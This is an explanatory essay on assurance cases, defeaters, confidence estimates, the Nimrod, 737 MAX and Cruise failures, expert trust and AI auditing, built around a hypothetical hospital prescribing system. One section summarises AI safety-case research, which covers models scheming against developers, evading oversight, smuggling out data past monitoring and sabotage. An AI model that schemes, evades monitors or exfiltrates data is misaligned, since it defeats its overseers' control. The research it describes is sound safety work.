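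Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, guard against this mistake by requiring two claims above each item of evidence. The lower claim states what was measured, and the upper one what that means for the system. In their example, testers measure how much of a program their tests exercised, and engineers conclude that the program contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging code that a fault might activate. The step from the lower claim to the upper one needs its own justification. If the hospital had written "the system refused 500 records with an empty field" beneath "the system refuses every ineligible patient", a ward clerk reading the two might have asked about transfers.

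### Defeaters and indefeasible justification

The restamped date is a defeater, a fact that undermines a step in the argument. Engineers took the term from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, cites the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished defeaters that contradict a claim from those that cast doubt on whether it follows from the evidence. If another hospital found five serious errors in 10,000 of version 4.3's prescriptions, that would contradict the first subclaim. The restamped date only shows that the second subclaim does not follow from the tests. Rushby finds this classification less useful than a systematic way of proposing defeaters.

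From Plato until the early twentieth century, philosophers generally took knowledge to be justified true belief. Bertrand Russell raised a difficulty in 1912. Someone looks at a clock that reads two and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but she is right by luck. Edmund Gettier published further cases in 1963. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Many philosophers responded by adding a condition to the definition. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that the justification must also be undefeated, which means roughly that the believer could learn no further truth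 that would destroy it.

Rushby adapts this condition into a standard for engineers, whose justification is "indefeasible" when they have considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their verdict. The hospital's daily log shows why a true belief is not enough. If the log prints "4.3" because a technician once typed that into a settings file, it works like Russell's stopped clock. The board is right about the version today, but it will still believe the version is 4.3 after the maker installs 4.4. The log should read the number from the running software.

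Many engineers think no safety argument can be this tight, because nobody can be sure of having thought of every hazard. Rushby answers by adding a subclaim that the listed hazards are the only ones. The conclusion then follows strictly, and reviewers can concentrate their doubts on the evidence for that subclaim, such as how the engineers searched for hazards and how well that method has worked in the past.

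This helps even when the added subclaim is false. Suppose the board wants to conclude that patients will be no worse off without the doctors' signatures. It would have to add that prescribing errors are the only way removing the doctors could hurt anyone. Once written down, that subclaim looks doubtful, because a doctor who signs a renewal may notice that nobody has examined the patient for two years. The loss of that check would not show up in the pharmacist's count of errors.

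Because nobody knows everything, Rushby softens the standard by accepting a justification when people cannot *imagine* new evidence that would change their minds. This is a large concession, because Lehrer and Paxson's condition depends on the facts, whether or not anyone has thought of them, while what people can imagine depends on who they are and how hard they try. A board of managers might never imagine the restamped date that a ward clerk sees every week. The board should therefore ask who looked for defeaters, for how long, and what they found. Rushby would keep a record of every challenge in the case, including those successfully answered, so that later reviewers can examine them.

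### Whether a learned system can meet the standard

Rushby's standard assumes that engineers can predict how a system will behave in its surroundings and can understand nearly everything that matters about it. Aircraft makers accept burdensome restrictions to keep this true. A single adaptive control program could fly an aircraft both at take-off and at cruising height, but regulators consider such programs too unpredictable. Makers instead use up to 30 separate programs, each certified individually, with complex rules for switching between them. This caution has some basis, because adaptive control contributed to the crash of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes, which killed the pilot.

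A learned model on a hospital ward satisfies neither assumption. Nobody can list every detail in a patient's record that affects its doses, and patients will have combinations of illnesses that nobody tested. Many discoveries could change the board's verdict, such as finding that the model prescribes differently on different wards, so the standard cannot be met if taken literally.

The problem affects the three subclaims unequally. The second and third concern ordinary software, which engineers can read line by line, so a determined search might find nearly every defeater. The first concerns the model itself, but the evidence for it is a sample. If the 30,000 prescriptions fairly represent future ones, mistakes that nobody knew to look for will appear in them about as often as on the wards. The reviewers can then look for defeaters in the sample instead of the model, asking whether the hospital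 has added a drug to its list since the test, or whether a new kidney clinic has begun to refer patients. That search has no natural end either, but hospital staff know far more about their patients than anyone knows about the inside of the model.

For systems like this, Rushby would still require a search for everything that could go wrong, but would accept weaker evidence where nothing better exists and rely on monitoring for what nobody can predict. For example, software in a driverless car can use a map to predict that a petrol station will appear on the left and a mailbox on the right, then check that the car's vision system reports both. Passing that check shows that the vision system is interpreting the road with some accuracy, though not that it is safe. Another kind of monitor compares the current situation with those from earlier trouble-free operation and raises an alarm at anything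 new. The hospital could use this kind of monitor to send a patient to a doctor if her record looked unlike any of the 30,000.

Monitoring helps only if there is something safe to do when it detects a problem. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots. One of them misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died. Rushby doubts that any automatic fallback could have guaranteed safe flight without a reliable airspeed reading. A hospital with doctors on duty usually has a better fallback, provided the patient can wait.

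Rushby accepts that assurance cases for autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings "cannot be watertight", and suggests that a plausible goal is to perform at least as well as a human. The hospital's assurance case is somewhere between an aircraft's and a driverless car's, because the hospital can exclude types of patients the system was not tested on, while a car must handle whatever is on the road.

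### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the first subclaim, 90% sure of the second once the hospital has fixed the dates, and 98% sure of the third. If her doubts about the three are independent, she can multiply these figures to get 84% confidence in the top claim. If the doubts may be connected, she can add them instead (5% + 10% + 2% = 17%) and be at least 83% sure of the top claim.

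These simple methods work badly for large cases. With 20 subclaims, each held with 95% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 36%, and adding the doubts leaves no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby used both methods in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use, because the methods always produce very low confidence in the top-level claim and hardly reflect how the argument fits together.

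Their new method combines confidence differently depending on why a step has several subclaims. If two different checks address the same worry, as when engineers both test a program and analyse its code, the combined confidence can be higher than either check gives alone. If the subclaims cover separate parts of a whole, the assessor takes a weighted average. Multiplying is still right for the hospital's case, because the top claim depends on all three subclaims. An average could stay high because of strong evidence about the error rate, even if the system was treating the wrong patients.

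Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for how doubt about an argument affects risk. If *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

*R* = *P* × *R*(correct) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(wrong)

Suppose the system makes one serious error in 10,000 prescriptions if the hospital's argument is correct, and one in 100 if it is wrong. If *P*, the probability that the argument is correct, is 95%, the overall risk is about six in 10,000, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Raising *P* to 99% reduces the risk to about two in 10,000. Improving the system so that it made no errors when the argument was correct would reduce the risk only to five in 10,000. On these figures, the board would gain more by looking for mistakes in its argument than by asking for a better model.

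Calculations like these look precise, but Graydon and Holloway of NASA doubt that anyone should base a decision on them. For each of 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence, they looked for an example in which it gave an implausible answer, and they found one for nine. Of the other three, they had no worked example to build on for two, and the example for the third didn't suit the purpose.

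In one kind of counterexample, engineers have good evidence for all but one of an argument's many subclaims, yet several techniques still produce high confidence in the whole argument. A plain average of 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 5% is 90.5%, even though the poorly supported subclaim may concern a fatal hazard. The result can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the author splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. With another technique, which accounts for whether the list of hazards is complete, reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 90% to 86%.

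Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. One team tested its technique on 31 master's students. The students' repeated judgements of the same argument differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale, and the technique's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate, but nobody checked whether it did. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

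Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach, Assurance 2.0, avoids the counterexamples by leaving numbers until last. Assessors first check that every step is logically valid and that its evidence is good enough. They then challenge the argument with defeaters, and must either answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They assign a number only if the argument survives. A subclaim at 5% would never reach that stage, because nobody would have accepted it as true. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example about splitting a subclaim contrived, since a tenth of a test programme deserves less confidence than the whole.

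This deals with the counterexamples, but it leaves most of the work to the people who decide which subclaims to accept. It also does not meet Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation, because only experiments or historical records could show that systems with higher-scoring arguments are safer.

Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, before which American officials disagreed, without realising it, about what a "fair chance" of success meant. But they also mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low while engineers worried about its seals in cold weather. Numbers are best used to compare parts of an argument and decide where more evidence would help most. Slides by Bloomfield (2024) describe the purpose of the calculation as exploring trade-offs, not delivering a verdict.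 The evaluator gives the verdict in a written statement that begins "I judge the proposed system to be", followed by a term such as "adequately safe" or "unsafe".

### How practitioners become confident

People who write and review assurance cases for a living mostly don't use the calculations. In 2024, researchers interviewed 19 of them about how they assess confidence in a case. The methods they most often mentioned were review (often by colleagues), searching for defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The obstacles they mentioned to using formal assessment methods more were the extra work, poor guidance, the subjectivity of the results, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

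Nineteen interviews can't show how common each practice is across the industry or whether it catches mistakes, since they only record what people report doing. Still, the interviewees describe a profession that relies heavily on judgement. A reviewer has to decide whether a reason is good enough, whether someone has properly answered a defeater, and whether a checklist item applies. The engineer on the hospital's board, who insists on counting errors, would have to use similar judgement to approve or reject the whole case.

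Unlike the board member, the reviewer has a written argument with a reason for each step, so another reviewer can point to the step about kidney tests and say what is wrong with it. A faulty step is much harder to find in "the maker has a good reputation and the trial went smoothly". Writing an argument down helps only if someone then tries to find faults in it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had an approved safety case. The official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

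The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found that it was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. Those working on it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The inquiry concluded, in a summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that a competent and careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

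*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a talk to nuclear engineers, describes how the Nimrod safety case failed. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few knew that a safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although it left 40% of the risks open or without proper precautions, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment that held both fuel and hot pipes.

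People believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because they misused its past record. The aircraft had aged and its workload had changed during those 30 years, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. Anyone looking for defeaters would have asked what those leaks meant, but people who already believed the conclusion had no reason to look. The hospital's board could make the same mistake if it asked the maker to write the case after a successful trial, without involving the ward staff.

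Before Haddon-Cave, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard complaints that safety cases were bureaucratic, that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground, and that using outside consultants to write safety cases was, in one railway inspector's words, "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave also warns that a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when the people drawing it start with "the system is safe" at the top and work down. He has seen diagrams yards long, and thinks such complexity gives false comfort.

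Even so, he calls safety cases invaluable and wants to keep them. The inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases", to make clear that they are meant to manage risk and not to assume safety. It also recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argued in a 2011 article that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Rushby calls confirmation bias the main objection to assurance cases.

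He replies that the best protection is to have several reviewers with different points of view attack the case, each asking "what if this happens?" or "what if that is not true?" He thus accepts much of what Leveson wants, since a reviewer looking for defeaters is trying to show that the argument fails. His approach differs in timing, because a reviewer usually sees a case once it is finished, and often after the maker has designed the system, when changes cost more. Engineers who start by asking how a system could kill someone may design it differently.

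Rushby also admits that perhaps only the maker and a regulator ever read an assurance case written for a single product, while a whole industry examines a published standard. He proposes that industries agree on templates, which makers would then adapt to their own systems. He defends assurance cases against traditional standards on the grounds that a standard also relies on an argument, but nobody has written it down, so its weaknesses are harder to find.

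The hospital could follow Leveson's advice and still use an assurance case. Before anyone drafts the argument, it could ask nurses, pharmacists and ward clerks to list ways the system might seriously harm a patient. The authors would then have to address each harm on the list, and the board could see which ones they had left out.

### Safety cases for AI systems

Several groups have recently tried to write templates of the kind Rushby wanted for AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates and classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that go into them. It includes a worked example of an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders.

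Lee and colleagues give three reasons why traditional safety cases don't transfer easily to AI. Developers of general-purpose models often discover what a model can do only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so an assessor may only be able to argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. An application may also run on another company's model, which that company can change without notice.

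Developers can best support claims about what a model is unable to do. To make an "inability" argument, they start from a harm, such as a serious cyberattack, list the skills it would require, and show that the model fails tests of those skills. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind made such an argument about scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers. They tested models' ability to get around oversight and to understand their own situation, and argued that a model that fails those tests almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming. The obvious reason to doubt an inability argument is that the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. Developers also can no longer make the claim once models improve enough. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the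 model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons or others like them.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent harm. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched such an argument for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might smuggle out sensitive data. In their sketch, testers build models that try to do this, and the developer measures how often its monitoring stops them. The argument depends on the testers' models being at least as good at smuggling as the real one could be, and on the monitoring working as well in use as in the test. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sketched another argument that year, about people who try to misuse an AI assistant. Their hypothetical developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and uses that to estimate how many people would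 give up. Both sketches show what evidence a developer would need, but neither shows that a real system is safe.

The hardest claim to support is that a capable model would not *try* to do harm. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched an argument for this claim, in which developers train a model to be honest by having AI systems debate each other. They said the argument would be compelling only if researchers solved a list of open problems. A developer can still combine weaker evidence about a model's behaviour with evidence about its limits. Anthropic did this in a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible.

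These cases cover specific harms, most of them catastrophic, so the hospital cannot rely on their conclusions. Even a convincing argument that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon does not support a claim about blood thinner doses. If the prescribing system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the board's third subclaim also needs more evidence, because that company could replace the model while the maker's software still reported version 4.3. The board should ask which model the system uses and whether its supplier will keep that exact version available.

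## Judging the experts and companies behind the evidence

No member of the hospital's board has looked at any of the 30,000 prescriptions. The board has read the report by the pharmacist, who relied on a laboratory for the kidney results and on published trials for the correct doses. The engineer asked for direct evidence, but the board has only other people's accounts of what that evidence shows.

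The board member who wanted to go by the maker's reputation can now ask why, if the board has to take the pharmacist's word, it can't take the maker's word too and skip the count.

### How far experts rely on one another

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that experts are in much the same position as the board. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took more years of work than one career allows and needed skills that no single physicist had. Some of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

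So either nobody knows the paper's result, or people can know something when others hold most of the evidence for it. Hardwig prefers the second view. He thinks a person can have good reason to believe a claim because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Her reasons are then largely about that other person. In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig says she has to assume that the expert is truthful, competent and conscientious, and knows the limits of his own knowledge. Some of these are moral qualities, so scientific knowledge depends partly on scientists' character. Hardwig also doubts that peer review and repeated experiments remove this dependence, since referees usually take the data as given and scientists seldom repeat one another's work.

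The count is still necessary, because Hardwig's chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The pharmacist can pass on what she found in 30,000 prescriptions. After the first month's trial nobody had counted anything, so nobody, however honest, could have told the board the error rate. The board therefore needs evidence about the system and about the people who report that evidence.

### What aircraft regulators assess

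Even regulators, who exist to check the evidence for themselves, may rely on judging the people behind it. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) studied how the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifies new airliners, and concluded that it mostly assesses the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft.

Downer begins with a test in which testers run an engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The FAA can't destroy an unlimited number of engines, so it tries to recreate the worst possible bird strike. Someone has to decide how fast the bird should be going and which part of the engine is most vulnerable, which depends on the shape of the fan blades. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly an aircraft's speed at takeoff or landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the maximum allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would be an easier test, because at 200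 knots the blade takes the largest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Air Line Pilots Association questioned whether anyone had proved that.

Settling this argument takes detailed knowledge of the blades that isn't in the rules, and most of the people who have it work for the manufacturer. The FAA therefore appoints some of the manufacturer's engineers to act on its behalf. These delegates typically have 15 to 20 years' experience. They oversee tests and check designs for aircraft they are working on, and the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA had about three delegates for each of its own certification staff in 1980, and about 11 in 1992. In some sections that dealt with the most complex systems, the ratio was over 30 to 1. By 1993, according to government auditors whom Downer cites, delegates were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work.

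Delegation saves money, but Downer thinks the FAA would need it even with an unlimited budget, because outsiders lack the familiarity that comes from building a machine. When Boeing submitted an advanced flight management system for the 747-400, the FAA delegated nearly all the work. An internal review found that FAA staff did not know the system well enough to say what the tests should require.

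On this account, the FAA can find out which engineers deserve to be believed. Its staff talk to them constantly and learn who is careful, who cuts corners and which designs worry their colleagues. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation and finds it elsewhere too. An official at Britain's Ministry of Defence described companies with some groups that were fit for safety-critical work and others that "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine".

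### Judging people on evidence

Downer's account seems to support the board member who prefers to judge the maker, but judgments of people can also rest on evidence. The hospital planted errors among the prescriptions and counted how many the pharmacist found, which measured how far the board could rely on her report. A regulator could likewise give delegates some flawed analyses to review, or compare the designs each delegate approved with the faults that later appeared in service.

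Downer says regulators depend on gossip that is neither exact nor verifiable. Some of it could be checked, though. If everyone says an engineer is careful, other people should find fewer mistakes in his work.

Downer's argument is stronger for very rare failures. A delegate may approve systems that should fail once in a billion hours and retire before any of them does. His record would look the same whether he had been careful or lucky. Regulators therefore have the same problem testing people as they do testing aircraft, and can only judge how those people work.

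The hospital is better placed because its pharmacist judges the model's results, and she can tell that a dose is too high without knowing how the model chose it. The board needs insiders mainly to tell it what she cannot see, such as what changed between versions 4.2 and 4.3 or what has gone wrong at other hospitals.

A great reputation is a poor substitute for either kind of check. Theodore Cooper was among the most respected bridge engineers in North America when he became consulting engineer for the Quebec Bridge. The Canadian government proposed that its own engineer review his specifications, but Cooper objected, and the government dropped the independent review out of respect for him. The designers had underestimated the bridge's weight, and when the error came to light, Cooper judged the extra stress acceptable. He supervised from New York because he was too ill to visit the site while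 the steelwork went up. On 29 August 1907 he telegraphed an order to add no more load, but the message did not reach the site in time. The bridge collapsed that afternoon, killing 75 workers.

### What Boeing did not tell the regulator

Manufacturers have a strong reason to want safe aircraft, and official inquiries have repeatedly cited it in defence of delegation. Downer gives the example of the DC-10. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, few bought its successor, and the manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. But Downer also notes that companies stake their survival on new aircraft selling well, and suspects that this pressure affects their attitude to risk.

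The Boeing 737 MAX crashes confirmed that doubt. Boeing had given the aircraft new software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

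The FAA group that decides what pilots must be taught knew about an early version of MCAS that acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. That November, after seeing the software act at low speed in a simulator, he messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither corrected the group's understanding. In 2021 Boeing admitted that the two men had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

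A House of Representatives committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew how long the pilot had taken, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

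The information came out because people died. Boeing first described MCAS to airlines by name about two weeks after the Lion Air crash, when investigators had the flight data. Boeing gave the pilot's messages to federal prosecutors in early 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until that October. The committee obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of records before it published its findings in 2020.

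Second-order regulation failed here partly because the FAA had stopped doing much of it. In the system Downer described, the FAA chose the delegates, usually from the manufacturer's nominees. Under rules the agency adopted in 2005, Boeing selected and managed them, so they had less contact with the FAA and more reason to please their employer. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. A regulator could have asked for this kind of evidence about people. A 2020 law restored the FAA's say in who the delegates are.

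An outsider could also have learned from Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines that Boeing would owe $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for the MAX. Boeing had a general interest in making safe aircraft, but a much more immediate interest in regulators deciding that simulator training was unnecessary. The hospital's board should look for similar incentives, such as a bonus for the maker's staff if the doctors' reviews end by a certain date.

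### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

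Cruise told reporters that its car had braked hard, but didn't mention the dragging. It also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road safety agency. The next day the company met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permits, and played a video of the crash. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits.

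A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to show the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. A hospital board reading that report should take into account that Cruise was the firm's client. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

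Much of what Cruise told people was true. A human driver had caused the first collision, and the Cruise car had braked. The DMV learned what was missing because someone else had the full account and passed it on. A hospital could easily end up relying on a maker's incomplete account too. The maker may truthfully report that no patient has died, without mentioning that a pharmacist at another hospital stopped a fatal dose. The board could protect itself by asking other customers, and by asking the maker for a signed statement of every serious error it knows of, including those someone caught in time.

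### Tests for people who are not experts

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He named five sources of evidence, and the hospital's board can use all of them.

| Goldman's source of evidence | What the board could look at |
|---|---|
| The arguments that the experts give, and how well they answer one another | Whether the maker's staff can answer the engineer's point about restamped kidney tests |
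| Agreement from other experts | Whether a second pharmacist, working separately, finds the same serious errors |
| Credentials, and the opinion of people qualified to judge the experts | The pharmacist's licence, and what other hospitals say about an outside reviewer |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the reviewer, and whether the fee depends on the verdict |
| Track record | How many planted errors the pharmacist caught, and whether the maker's earlier claims proved true |

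Listening to the arguments is the least dependable of the five methods for a layperson, who may mistake fluency for knowledge. The board can still notice when someone fails to address an objection.

As with Keren's two doctors, agreement among experts adds no support if they take one another's word. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If ten hospitals repeat the maker's figure for the system's error rate, the board still has only one source for that figure.

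Even independent experts can agree because they all define the problem in the same way. Downer cites an estimate that people could survive the impact in about 80% of US airline accidents, and that smoke and fire kill many of those who die in them. Campaigners have long called for smoke hoods and similar equipment, but Downer argues that the FAA finds it hard to make the case for such equipment because it defines a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. The board should therefore include people from different lines of work in its review. Utah's panel of five AI specialists might all agree about Doctronic's software and still miss something that any doctor would ask about.

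Researchers' interests can matter even when outsiders can't find fault with their work. Downer observes that research funded by tobacco companies looked the same to outsiders as independent research, and that courts and policymakers settled whether smoking causes lung cancer only when they stopped counting the industry's scientists as legitimate experts. They were right to do this, but they needed to know who had funded the research.

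Goldman was most hopeful about track records. A layperson who cannot follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. The board could likewise ask the maker to predict how many of the next 2,000 prescriptions the pharmacist will have to correct, and then compare the prediction with her count.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a simpler test, which is to look for evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. In her 2002 Reith Lectures on the BBC and in later talks, she argued that society should not simply aim for more trust, because trusting untrustworthy people is a mistake. The three qualities don't always go together. Nobody accused Cooper of dishonesty, and he had earned his reputation for competence, but he was not a reliable supervisor of a bridge he was too ill to visit. O'Neill also recommends noticing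 who makes themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want, as a shop does when it takes back goods without asking why. A maker does something similar when it gives the hospital the right to publish every error.

Both tests concern people, but the board must also assess a machine. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that people who use an AI assistant are trusting both the assistant and its developer. They say users need evidence about each one's competence and "alignment", meaning whether its goals and incentives fit the user's. They propose gathering this evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and governance by third parties.

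Much of the hospital's evidence so far, including the pharmacist's count and the proof about the dose checker, is at the design level. At the organisational level, the board could ask who at the company has the authority to delay a release. At the third level, it could find out whether any outside body examines the company and can penalise it. Strong evidence at one level does not make up for a gap at another. Boeing's delegates had excellent credentials and a regulator above them, but the practices between those two levels let a dangerous test result go unreported.

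Most of Manzini's team worked for Google, which makes AI assistants, so Goldman would want readers to consider their interests. But their advice partly goes against those interests, because it invites outsiders to examine companies like Google.

None of these tests reliably reveals when a competent company with a good record has left something out. The DMV could have applied all of Goldman's tests to Cruise on 3 October, but it would still have needed the complete video to learn about the dragging.

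### What a patient can check

A patient collecting a prescription can do very little of this, because she has no access to the pharmacist's count and perhaps ten minutes to think about it. Manzini and colleagues describe an attitude that suits her position, one that some philosophers call "confidence" and distinguish from trust. It rests on outside safeguards such as professional rules and the law instead of beliefs about anyone's motives. People who arrive at an unfamiliar hospital usually have confidence in this sense, since they know nothing about the doctors on duty.

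Confidence is reasonable only if the safeguards work, and the patient has to rely on the board to check most of that. She can still ask a person O'Neill's questions: whether the hospital tells her that software wrote the prescription, whether a named clinician can explain why she is getting this drug, and whether somebody calls back if she reports a problem. If the hospital fails on these points, she has a reason to ask for a doctor.

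The prescription can also help. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that people have adequate grounds to rely on an AI system's output only if, among other things, the system shows the limits of its competence and lets them inspect and challenge its answer. The paper is about professionals such as doctors and lawyers, but part of the idea also applies to patients. The label could give the date of the kidney test the system used. A patient can't calculate her own dose, but she may well remember having a newer test last week.

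She can also understand a conflict of interest. Downer argues that regulators who present certification as pure measurement shut the public out of a discussion it could sensibly join, about how closely manufacturers' interests match those of regulators. The hospital should tell patients who checked the system and who paid for the checking, because many will recognize the conflict if the maker did both.

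### The access that outside reviewers need

Reviewers who depend on what a company chooses to show them are in the DMV's position. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With "black-box" access, reviewers can ask the model questions and read its answers. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With "white-box" access, they can examine everything and retrain the model to see what it can do. Reviewers also need information about how the company built and tested the model, and enough time to use that information.

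*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It calls for independent auditors to examine the companies that make the most capable AI models, roughly as accountants examine a company's finances. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and typical access | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
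|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of incidents and decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
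| 3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, internal messages about safety, the right to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the computer hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and would probably have accepted Boeing's early description of MCAS. A level 2 auditor might have found the test pilot's ten seconds in the records or in an interview, but only by sampling the right ones. A level 3 auditor would have had a good chance of catching the problem, being able to question anyone and read internal messages. Brundage and colleagues think level 3 is at least very difficult for AI companies today and level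 4 is infeasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of highly capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

They also warn against auditing only what a company puts forward. A company may have dozens of versions of a model in use, and an auditor who finds that the best-known one is well controlled may wrongly conclude that the others are too. They say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about whatever they couldn't see, as financial auditors may do. Companies then have less to gain by hiding things.

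Evaluators with more access can still have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the catastrophic frauds at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what financial auditors can fail to prevent when they earn most of their income from a few large clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

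### The access they get now

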